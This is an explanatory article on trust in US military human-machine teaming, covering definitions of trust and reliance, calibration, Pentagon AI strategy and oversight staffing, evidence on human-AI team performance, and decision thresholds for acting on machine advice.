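# Human-machine teaming in the US military: the role of trust and how researchers try to build it

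## What human-machine teaming and trust mean

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share a task and adjust to each other's actions. The US Department of Defense hopes to work this way with uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and planning software. Whether it can do so depends partly on trust, because pilots may not use a machine they distrust and may act on its errors if they trust it too much. Military writers have borrowed much of the vocabulary for this from earlier research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial plants.

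In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, in flight. According to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives", which the uncrewed jet's autonomy software turned into flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The YFQ-44A is a collaborative combat aircraft, one of a class of partly autonomous jets that the Air Force plans to fly under the direction of fighter pilots. In an earlier test with a different drone, the MQ-20, the directives covered tactical manoeuvres, changes of waypoint, patrol patterns and simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

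That scene illustrates most of the field's basic terms. The software is an agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions towards a goal with some independence. If it only recommended an intercept and left the choice to the pilot, it would be decision support. Trust is the pilot's attitude towards the software, and trustworthiness is how well the software actually performs. Reliance is how the pilot acts on that attitude, for example by leaving the patrol to the second jet or checking its every turn.

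### Robots, software agents and decision support

A jet is the most visible of several kinds of machine partner. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups the machines by the form in which people encounter them. One group is robots and vehicles, which act in the physical world. Examples include the YFQ-44A and a robotic mule that researchers have simulated as a companion to an infantry squad.

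Virtual agents have no body but have a visible presence or their own identity. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by US Army researchers, describes one called RoboLeader, a planning agent that acts as an intermediary between one operator and a group of robots. In one set of experiments, RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy.

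Embedded AI has neither a body nor an identity. The user sees only its output, usually as decision support, such as a ranking, a recommendation or a warning on a display. In Squad X, an experiment by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software combined what soldiers and uncrewed vehicles had sensed and sent the result to the squad's handheld devices. A soldier reading one of these devices might not think of the software as a partner.

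Trust seems to develop differently depending on the system's form. Konaev and colleagues point to research in which people began with high expectations of intelligent systems, especially virtual and embedded ones. After an error, the same people tended to overcorrect and rate the system as less reliable than it was. A result about trust in a robot therefore may not hold for a warning on a screen, and much of the evidence in this field covers only one form.

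### Tools and teammates

A machine can help a soldier reach a goal without being a teammate, as a rifle does. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from the British defence institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, defines a team as a human and a machine in a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both. It gives the example of a drone that an operator sends into contested airspace under set rules of engagement. The rules limit what the drone does, but it classifies targets without direct intervention, and its output can change the operator's next decision. Artillery involves no such loop, because the crew can predict what the gun will do, barring anomalies and miscalculations, and the gun produces no information or behaviour of its own that the crew must take into account.

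The loop makes the human and the machine interdependent, which Kaushal and colleagues treat as the defining feature of teaming. People generally do better at tasks that depend on context, and machines at those that need speed, precision, repetition or very large volumes of data, so each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Interdependence also distinguishes teaming from full autonomy, where people only design and start the system and it makes its own decisions.

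The feedback test is fairly easy to pass. A radar that sorts its own contacts passes because it changes what its operator does next, and the operator's settings change what it reports. Other writers require more. The Army review grades agents by how far they share the initiative with a person. At the lowest level, an agent reports critical information as it arises or asks for clarification when a situation is uncertain. At a higher level, it takes over in predefined circumstances, such as when the operator is overloaded, and hands the initiative back once the subtask is done. At the highest level, it monitors the task, compares its own capabilities with the person's, and decides whether to step in. Even then, a human often has final authority, especially in military settings. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stressed that humans kept oversight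 of weapon release.

The Pentagon's ambition lies near the top of that scale. According to Konaev and colleagues, the department wants machines that adapt to the state of their human teammates, anticipate their intentions, and apply what they have learned to new situations. The same researchers judged in 2021 that intelligent systems were still largely tools by that standard. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a continuing shift from tools to teammates and complain that the essential terms remain unsettled. The October flight fits their description. In the Air Force's public account, the pilot gave the jet directives and the jet executed them, with no mention of the jet adjusting to the pilot. The flight was also a demonstration with one aircraft. Most systems in service are closer to tools than that jet, and some researchers dispute whether any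 of them should be called "teammates".

Armed forces have a particular reason to care about the difference. Many Western militaries say they follow a doctrine called mission command, in which a commander states the intent and the limits, then trusts subordinates to choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues asked whether a machine could meet the principles of this doctrine. For several, they answered both yes and no, depending on the machine's role and the people around it. One of the principles is mutual trust, which in the Australian doctrine they draw on means that commander and subordinate trust each other. Although a pilot can trust software, it is much less clear what it would mean for the software to trust the pilot.

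### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of work on trust between people and trust in machines, gives one of the two definitions of trust that researchers cite most. It defines trust as an attitude: a person's sense that an agent will help achieve the person's goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust adds nothing when the outcome is certain, and it hardly matters when failure would do no harm or the person does not depend on the agent. It matters most when people cannot fully supervise the agent, because they have to rely on trust instead. A pilot flying one jet, for example, cannot follow every control movement of a second, and nobody in the cockpit fully understands the code.

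Konaev and colleagues at CSET define trust more narrowly, as a person's confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its defined tasks and goals. This definition has the advantage of covering a line of text on a display as easily as a robot, but it leaves out vulnerability. An engineer watching the October flight from the ground, or a laboratory volunteer rating a simulated robot on a questionnaire, could trust the system in this sense while risking nothing. Lee and See's definition is therefore the better guide to combat, though it is harder to reproduce in an experiment.

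Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed the other much-cited definition in 1995, for trust within organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is an intention, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, reconciles the two with a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention. Lee and See had already placed trust in a longer chain, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow.

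Trust and reliance need separate names because circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Suppose a pilot asks an uncrewed jet to sort radar contacts into friendly and hostile. The software does this well over open sea and badly over a crowded coast. Its trustworthiness depends on how well it does the task, regardless of anyone's opinion. The pilot has used it only at sea and trusts it. When the flight reaches the coast, the software becomes less trustworthy, but the pilot still trusts it as much as before.

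Then a contact appears so close that identifying it by eye is faster than handing it to the software, so the pilot does the job alone, still trusting the software but not relying on it. An hour later, the software has made two obvious errors and the pilot no longer trusts it. But the pilot is now short of fuel and busy with two radio calls, and relies on the software's labels anyway because there is no time to check them.

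The example is invented, but Lee and See list all of its causes, which are lack of time, workload and the effort of engaging the automation. They add operators' confidence in their own skill. They also report real data in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. A survey that finds high trust among soldiers is therefore weak evidence about what they will do with the machine.

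### Where a person's trust comes from

Two pilots can fly with the same software on the same day and trust it to different degrees, partly because the pilots themselves differ. Konaev and colleagues use a scheme that divides trust by its source into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, personality and culture. In a survey of 18,000 adults, 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States, and younger people trusted it more than older ones. Nationality is an unreliable guide, however, as an earlier study of negative attitudes towards robots found the most positive views among its American participants. People with a trusting disposition are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See describe an experiment on automation of constant reliability,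 in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and the others only 18.7 per cent. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. People who are under high stress, in an emergency or doing several tasks at once tend to follow a machine's recommendations even when other signs suggest it is wrong. Learned trust comes from experience, which does not reliably improve judgement. Skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who have worked with very dependable automation are worse at noticing a malfunction when the automation is in control than when they are working manually. Training can make people more alert to a system's normal failure rate, or less alert as they become familiar with the system.

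The sources of trust also combine. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Konaev and colleagues find that all of these sources contributed: the operators were junior in age and rank, their training reinforced dependence on the automation, and they were under pressure because they expected missile attacks.

The rest of the difference comes from what each pilot knows about the machine. Lee and See divide this knowledge into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including its record, its reliability and its ability at the task in hand. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. With the uncrewed jet, the pilot could learn about performance from a log of past flights, about process from an explanation of how the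 software weighs radar returns, and about purpose from a statement that the designers built it for patrols over water.

People reason from one basis for trust to another. A pilot who knows how the software works can guess how it will perform over a coast without having seen it there. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases but is fragile when it has only one. This would explain why one bad flight sometimes destroys an operator's trust and sometimes barely reduces it.

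Lee and See describe people as basing trust partly on calculation, but also on category and reputation, and above all on feeling. In one experiment, false alarms slowed people's responses to later warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were cancelled the effect. A plant operator whose controls had moved to a computer felt uneasy without the sound of the boiler and the colour of its fire, although the computer presumably supplied better numbers.

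Trust in machines only partly resembles trust between people. Trust in another person ultimately depends on that person's motives, and a machine has no motives beyond those of its designers. Trust between people also often starts from observed reliability and only later becomes faith, whereas trust in a machine can start as faith, as it did for operators in one study who had read a description of what the automation was for.

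Responsibility may matter as well. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted the decision to delegate more strongly when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it with a machine. If so, the effect should be strong in the US military, whose ethical principles for AI leave responsibility with humans.

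### Calibration, over-trust and under-trust

The aim in most of the literature is calibration, which means matching a person's trust to the machine's trustworthiness in the situation at hand, rather than increasing trust in general. If the software sorts contacts badly over a coast, people should have little trust in it there, and a display or training course that raised their trust would do harm.

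Over-trust is more trust than the machine's performance warrants. It leads to what Lee and See call misuse, which is relying on automation where its assumptions no longer hold. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Under-trust, which they call distrust, is less trust than the machine's performance warrants. It leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the controllers would have brought.

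A person can have roughly the right level of trust overall and still trust a machine too much or too little in particular cases. Lee and See therefore add two further qualities, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, "the software sorts contacts well at sea when the data link is clean" is more specific than "the software is good," and far more useful to a pilot who has to decide now.

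Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong cue (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Konaev and colleagues use the term for excessive trust itself. This usage is common, but it blurs a useful distinction, because over-trust is an attitude and automation bias is a pattern of behaviour. The pilot with the fuel problem, who no longer trusted the labels but accepted them anyway, could commit either error without over-trust. Konaev and colleagues trace both errors partly to the human habit of choosing whichever option takes the least mental effort.

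## Why the Pentagon wants human-machine teams and sees trust as the limit

The US military used autopilots, guided missiles and automated air defences long before its planners wrote about machines as partners. Two advisory reports developed the case for partnership. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the service's chief scientist, describes airmen and software passing tasks back and forth as conditions change. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense, studied autonomy across all the services. Neither report was official policy, but the Defense Department's later strategies give much the same reasons for partnership.

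### Speed, danger and numbers

Speed is the most common reason for wanting human-machine teams. The Air Force scientists pointed to cyber attacks, which can be too fast and too numerous for people to answer, so defensive software has to react in milliseconds. The Board made a similar case for planning air operations, which often takes several days. Staff identify objectives, select targets, gather intelligence and coordinate forces one step after another, and each step starts from information that is already ageing. Software that kept this information up to date could suggest changes to the plan much sooner. In its current strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) goes further and describes today's threats as too fast, numerous and complex for human operators to manage alone.

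The Pentagon also wants human-machine teams so that fewer people are exposed to attack. The Army wants to run resupply convoys with fewer soldiers, and the research organisation RAND studied a convoy in which soldiers ride in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. Konaev and colleagues report that RAND projected this design would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. However, each remaining soldier must do more of the sensing and deciding, which makes automation bias more likely. The Air Force applies the same idea to combat aircraft. A fighter carries its sensors, weapons and pilot in one airframe, whereas a cheap drone could carry sensors ahead of the pilot, and the Air Force could accept losing it.

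The department also wants each person to direct more machines. By the Board's figures, the department had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft in 2016, about 40 per cent of all its aircraft, but people operated the vast majority of its uncrewed systems by remote control. Remote control keeps pilots out of danger but does not reduce the number needed. One person can direct several aircraft only if each aircraft handles its own navigation and routine decisions. Even then, automation may not reduce the number of people needed. The Air Force scientists pointed to an "irony of automation" in crewed flight, where automation often reduced the already light work of cruising and added to the work of take-off and landing.

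### Why people stay in the plan

These reasons would support full autonomy as well as teaming. The Air Force scientists preferred teams partly because automation is brittle, meaning it works well in situations its designers foresaw but needs a person in others. They expected that problem to last because more complex software has more bugs and an enemy will create situations nobody designed for. The Board added that a company can often simplify its machines' surroundings, as in a warehouse, or leave the hard parts of a job to people, but a military force has to operate in whatever terrain it finds, against someone trying to defeat the machine.

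Both reports allow exceptions. Software on the F-16 detects an imminent crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, levels the wings and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force scientists class this as full autonomy. The task is narrow, and by the time the software acts, it is too late to consult the pilot.

The other reason for keeping people is that the department wants human judgement over the use of force. A 2012 directive, which the Board summarises, distinguishes weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, weapons that a person supervises and can stop, and weapons that select and attack targets on their own once activated. It requires a much stricter review before anyone develops weapons of the third kind, but does not ban them. "Human judgement" in this policy therefore does not always mean a person approves each shot.

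In its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense promised to "empower, not replace, those who serve". Software would take over tedious work while people kept the higher-level reasoning. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Its personnel are to exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI systems (responsible), reduce unintended bias (equitable), and understand and document how the systems work (traceable). The systems are to have well-defined uses and pass tests within those uses (reliable), and people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (governable).

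### From "trust" to "speed wins"

The department then built a programme on these principles, called Responsible AI. Its 2022 plan for the programme states the goal as "Trust in DoD AI". The department expected trustworthy systems to overcome people's hesitancy and so speed up adoption, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

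The current strategy instead emphasizes speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the head of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the department to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where it must remove "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He used "Responsible AI" to mean models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The six-page memorandum mentions neither trust nor human-machine teaming.

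The Pentagon still supports the idea. The Air Force department's strategy, cleared for publication three months later, promises better decisions "through human-machine teaming", and in October GAO still described the 2020 principles as the basis of Responsible AI. But the January memorandum changes how the department funds AI projects. Funding is to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Usage measures reliance, and it rises just as much when soldiers over-trust a bad system, or when their commanders tell them to log in, as when they come to trust a good one. Only the measure of mission impact could distinguish these cases, and the memorandum leaves the design of that measure to the Pentagon's AI office.

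### The bottleneck argument

Those who see trust as the limit argue that a machine capable of a military task gives soldiers and commanders an advantage over an enemy only if they are willing to use it. The Defense Science Board concluded that without trust, the Defense Department will not adopt autonomous systems "except in extreme cases", such as missions that it cannot perform in any other way.

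The argument for human-machine teams assumes a capable machine, and for years that was its weakest point. In 2021 Konaev and colleagues judged that systems built on machine learning were largely unready for operations, apart from some that process information. They cited the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but did poorly with people who crossed away from a crossing or walked beside a bicycle. Distrust of such a system is well calibrated. AI has improved enormously since then, and officials had counted 378 uses of it across the department by February 2026, though that count doesn't measure how well the systems perform.

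There is better evidence that people turn down capable machines. Konaev and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human forecasts although algorithms generally forecast better, and other work in which people disliked the idea of machines making morally weighty decisions, including military ones. The Board took a wider view of whose trust matters, naming not only operators and commanders but also designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the American public. Even if a pilot trusts a drone, it won't be used if the commander will not send it or Congress will not fund it. Each of these groups needs different evidence; a cockpit display, for example, can persuade only the pilot.

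Whether people use a machine depends less on their willingness in an armed force than in most workplaces. Commanders can order a unit to use a system. After a malfunction, its return to service depends on safety rules and risk assessments, regardless of how the crew feels. Some tasks also have no human alternative, such as responding to a cyber attack within milliseconds. Trust is most likely to limit use when a person could do the job without the machine and is free to ignore it, as an infantry soldier can with a recommendation on a handheld screen.

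Using a system does not guarantee a military advantage, though enthusiasts often assume it does. Patriot crews were using their system when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The Board warned against both over-trust and under-trust, which is a more careful position than saying that soldiers need to trust AI more.

### The Board's six barriers

The Board listed six things that stand in the way of trust, even when designers have built a competent and reliable machine.

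1. The machine does not sense or think as a person does. It may have different sensors and data from its human teammates, and may reach its conclusions by a route that no person would take.
2. The machine lacks awareness of itself and its surroundings. It may not register ice on a wing or a false GPS signal, or recognise that it has left the conditions its designers assumed.
3. People cannot observe, predict, direct or audit the machine well enough. They need to see its current state, anticipate its next action, step in to correct or stop it, and reconstruct its reasons afterwards.
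4. The person and the machine do not understand their common goals. In many airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation, the crew had one goal, such as staying on the approach path, while the flight computer had another, such as abandoning the landing.
5. The interface is poor. Pointing and clicking with a mouse can be too slow for two parties who have to coordinate under time pressure.
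6. The machine learns. As its abilities and limits change, it outgrows the tests it passed before anyone fielded it.

All six barriers describe the machine or the user's connection to it, not the user's age, temperament or past experience, which also affect trust. The Board's barriers are thus mostly gaps in trustworthiness, or in people's ability to judge it from their position. The Board therefore said designers should make the machine competent for its mission and make it easy for people to tell, during the mission, whether it is still working within its limits. It suggested giving human teammates a record of what a machine has trained on and done, much as a new commander uses a soldier's rank and service history to judge what to expect.

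The sixth barrier conflicts with the idea of a machine teammate, because the department wants partners that adapt, and a partner that adapts may stop behaving as its teammates expect. Konaev and colleagues cite Heather Roff and David Danks, who argue that people build trust through repeated interactions that reveal the other party's values and preferences, and that a battlefield is a dangerous place to learn these about a weapon that keeps changing. Upgrades may have a similar effect. If the Pentagon does replace its models within 30 days of each new release, operators will often work with software whose behavior they have not yet learned.

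### How much research was about trust

Although the Pentagon sees trust as the limit on human-machine teaming, Konaev and colleagues argued in a 2021 brief for CSET that it mostly did not study trust. They drew on an earlier CSET review of basic, applied and advanced research in the 2020 budget documents of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA. Of the 789 research components related to autonomy, 18 (about 2 per cent) mentioned the word "trust", as did 11 of the 287 related to AI (about 4 per cent).

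A footnote adds an important caveat to the count. Many other descriptions contained related words, such as reliability, robustness, explainability and transparency, which Konaev and colleagues regard as elements of trust but not the same thing as trust. Their complaint is therefore narrower than it looks from the numbers. The department was paying for work on features that ought to earn trust, an approach they call trying to "build trust into the system", but gave much less attention to how people respond to those features. The keyword count also cannot show how much money went to either kind of work, and it describes budgets that are now six years old.

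They offered two explanations. The first is that trust is abstract and hard to measure, which makes it awkward to fund. The second is that the wider field had studied ordinary automation far more than autonomous or learning systems, so the military gap partly reflected a gap in academic research.

One argument for studying people directly is that the same feature can affect them differently. In a study of automated driving, researchers at the Army Research Laboratory sorted participants into four groups by demographics, personality, response to uncertainty and first impressions of the automation. The groups' facial expressions suggested different reactions to the same automation. The researchers concluded that some people may not need a changed display or a statement of the machine's intent. If so, engineers who design a system to earn one crew's trust cannot assume that another crew will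 trust it in the same way. However, facial expressions are an indirect measure of trust, and a driving study provides little evidence about combat.

### Whether a team beats its best member

The argument so far assumes that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Chess used to be the favourite evidence for this. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using several computers, beating grandmasters who also had machine help. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, said they won because they had a better process for getting the machines to examine the right positions and for choosing between the machines' answers. Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defense when the Pentagon took up teaming, used the story to argue for it.

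The chess example is dated, because programs are now so much stronger than any person that it is hard to see what a human partner would add in most games. Chess was also always an easier test than combat, since both players can see the whole board and neither tries to jam the other's computer.

The Air Force scientists were already more cautious in 2015. They reported that people tend to combine a recommendation with what they already know, which takes time, so an imperfect decision aid can slow a decision without making it more accurate. People are also more likely to make mistakes with bad advice than with none. Software that criticised a plan after the person had made it worked much better, because it did not steer the person's first judgement.

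A much larger body of evidence supports that caution. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options. The combination tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, though far fewer experiments had tested these. Adding the AI helped when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed the people, adding them made its results worse.

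This last result makes sense if people often cannot tell when the machine is right. People who know more than the software can usually spot its bad suggestions, but those who know less will overrule some of its good ones.

Two later trials with doctors had broadly similar results. Ethan Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses of written cases, and that GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors with or without it. In a 2025 trial on decisions about treatment and care, doctors using GPT-4 did better than those using conventional resources and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the machine is more likely to be the stronger partner in tasks like these.

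How much this weakens the Pentagon's case depends on the task. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, much as a soldier reads a recommendation or an analyst works with targeting software. The results are harder to apply to a pilot who hands a whole patrol to a second aircraft and does something else meanwhile, because the gain there comes from dividing the work. Where policy requires human judgement over force, the machine cannot be used alone, so the fair comparison is between the team and people working unaided, and the team usually does better. No such rule applies to logistics or cyber defence, where the evidence may favour leaving more of the job to the software.

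### Reliability, testing and oversight

Some people accept most of this evidence but do not think trust is the underlying problem. They argue that soldiers hesitate because nobody has shown them that the machine works, and that the hesitation will fade once somebody does. Konaev and colleagues give this view considerable support, writing that reliability may be even more critical than transparency or explanation. In one study they cite, participants lost trust in a simulated robotic mule when it made errors, and showing them more about its reasoning did not reduce that loss.

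Reliability depends on conditions, as with the contact-sorting software that worked at sea but not off a crowded coast. No test programme can cover every situation an enemy might invent. Better reliability makes high trust appropriate more often, but a person still has to notice when high trust is not appropriate.

A more practical complaint is that the Pentagon's testing is weak. Owen Daniels of CSET, quoted in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), argues that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits and helps the military manage risk. On this account, justified trust comes from testing, so a strategy that lists testing among its obstacles undermines that trust. The problem extends beyond AI. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations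 in December 2025 to improve the Pentagon's testing of weapons in general.

Supporters of the January strategy can answer that soldiers learn most from using a system. The memorandum calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback in days, and the Defense Science Board had also recommended demonstrations and experiments to build soldiers' trust. This answer is reasonable for frequent faults but works less well for rare ones. If a system fails once in a thousand uses, most of the soldiers who try it for a week will see no failures and will trust it more than they should.

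The complaint about oversight has the most recent evidence. Officials at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office told GAO that its Responsible AI division is meant to speed adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. The council through which the services coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials prioritised other work, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, during that gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they said collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure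 and had difficulty getting information about other services' practices.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Without monitoring, users would go on trusting a system that had begun to fail, because nobody would learn of the failure in time.

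These findings describe vacancies, meetings and paperwork. They do not show that any system failed or that any soldier refused to use one. Ten projects out of 378 are also too few to represent the rest. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define how the council works and to deal with the staffing shortage. The report does show that the Pentagon set up an organisation to produce justified trust, then left most of it unstaffed while calling for faster adoption. If soldiers lack good evidence about their machines, the staffing shortage is at least one likely cause.

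### The word "teammate"

Other critics object to calling a machine a teammate. In ordinary speech, a teammate shares the danger and can be blamed, which isn't true of an uncrewed jet. The department's own principles leave responsibility for AI with its personnel, which implies that the machine is equipment. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a similar argument in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*. He thinks designers who model computers on human partners neglect what computers do better than people and obscure who is responsible when something goes wrong. He would prefer that they build powerful tools that stay under human control.

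The objection is especially strong against Konaev and colleagues' version of the Pentagon's goal, in which soldiers develop the kind of trust in AI that they now place in fellow soldiers. Much of that trust concerns loyalty and courage, which software does not have. People may also come to trust machines this way without encouragement. In the research on the robotic mule, participants found the robot more humanlike, likeable and intelligent when it was reliable, so calling such a machine a teammate seems unlikely to help people remember its limits.

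Defenders reply that "team" describes how the work is organised, not the moral standing of its members. A military dog and its handler work as a team, though the dog can't be held legally responsible for its actions. The word draws attention to problems that designers of simple tools never face, such as who is doing which task, how control changes hands, and whether both parties are working toward the same goal. The airliner crews of the 1990s had this last problem when they tried to land with a system that everyone would have called a tool but that was still set to a different goal.

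## How trust turns into reliance, and how it is measured

An operator who gets advice from a machine has to decide whether to act on it. That decision depends partly on trust, but also on the operator's own skill and how serious each possible mistake would be. An operator who rejects advice may be showing good judgement rather than distrust, so anyone measuring trust needs a way to distinguish the two.

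### When to accept advice

If all mistakes cost the same, the operator should go with whoever is more likely to be right in the case at hand. Take an invented example. An operator labels vehicles in drone footage as military or civilian and, working alone, is right 80 per cent of the time in any weather. A software aid labels the same vehicles. It is right 90 per cent of the time in clear air, which accounts for 70 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent of the time in dust. Out of 100 vehicles, the operator can expect these results:

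| When the operator accepts the aid's label | Correct in clear air (of 70) | Correct in dust (of 30) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Always | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Only in clear air | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Only in dust | 56 | 18 | 74 |

An operator who switches from never accepting the aid's answer to always accepting it gains one vehicle in 100, while one who learns to accept it only in clear air gains seven. A course that only made the operator trust the aid more would therefore achieve almost nothing, but a course that taught the operator about dust would make the pair better than either alone. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations on average did not outperform the better of the human or the AI alone.

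How often people accept advice is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it. The best policy in the example accepts 70 per cent of the aid's labels, but an operator who accepted 70 per cent of them at random would get only 80.7 vehicles right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and separately compares the person's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task, who would get 87 right here. The operator who accepts at random relies the right amount but gets 6.3 fewer right than the rational decision-maker, because they fail to tell good advice from bad. Always accepting the advice leads to 6 fewer correct labels because the operator relies on it too much.

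In combat, mistakes seldom cost the same. Suppose a machine raises an alert about a threat, and let p be the probability that the alert is right. If the operator acts and there is no threat, the cost is C(false alarm). If the operator ignores the alert and the threat is real, the cost is C(miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of ignoring the alert is p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper choice when

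p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), following earlier work by Elkan, gives the same rule for software that sorts records into two classes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If an alert warns of incoming mortar fire, and missing a real attack is 99 times as bad as taking cover unnecessarily, soldiers should take cover whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. If an alert recommends firing at an aircraft, and shooting down a friendly one is four times as bad as letting an enemy through, soldiers should hold fire unless p exceeds 80 per cent. A soldier who trusts both systems equally, and puts p at 50 per cent each time, should therefore act on the mortar alert but not on the recommendation to fire.

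The rule assumes that correct decisions have no cost, but even a correct decision to launch a missile usually has one. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which studies software that detects an irregular heartbeat, corrects for this by counting only the extra cost of being wrong. It subtracts the cost of rightly doing nothing from the cost of a false alarm, and the cost of rightly acting from the cost of a miss. As the assumed probability of a stroke rose from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent, the threshold for acting fell from about 38 to 22 per cent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the simpler rule to alerts about cyber attacks and adds a safety margin, so that analysts also escalate very uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold.

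p can be much lower than the machine's overall accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 radar contacts are hostile, an aid that classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly will flag 9 hostile contacts and 99 harmless ones. Only about 8 per cent of its alerts are right, so a crew that ignores most of them may be following the rule exactly. Some machines display a probability with each alert, which helps only if it matches how often alerts with that probability are right.

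Operators rarely know p and have no time to work it out under fire, so they use their trust in the machine as a rough estimate. If they trust the machine too much, their estimate is too high.

### Questionnaires

Konaev and colleagues at CSET sort measures of trust into surveys, behaviour and signals from the body, and note that most assess trust indirectly, through its causes or effects. Surveys come closest to measuring the attitude itself. On one common scale, by the human-factors researcher Kristin Schaefer, people rate a robot from 0 to 100 on qualities such as dependability, predictability and responsiveness.

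Researchers do not fully agree on what such scales measure. In a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) re-analysed data from another widely used questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust in Automation, treating its items as measuring two things rather than one. If they are right, a single average score can hide a change in one of the two. By contrast, in a later study using Schaefer's scale, the positively worded items rose and fell so closely together that the researchers merged them into one score. People answering such items may be reporting one general impression rather than making a separate judgement each time.

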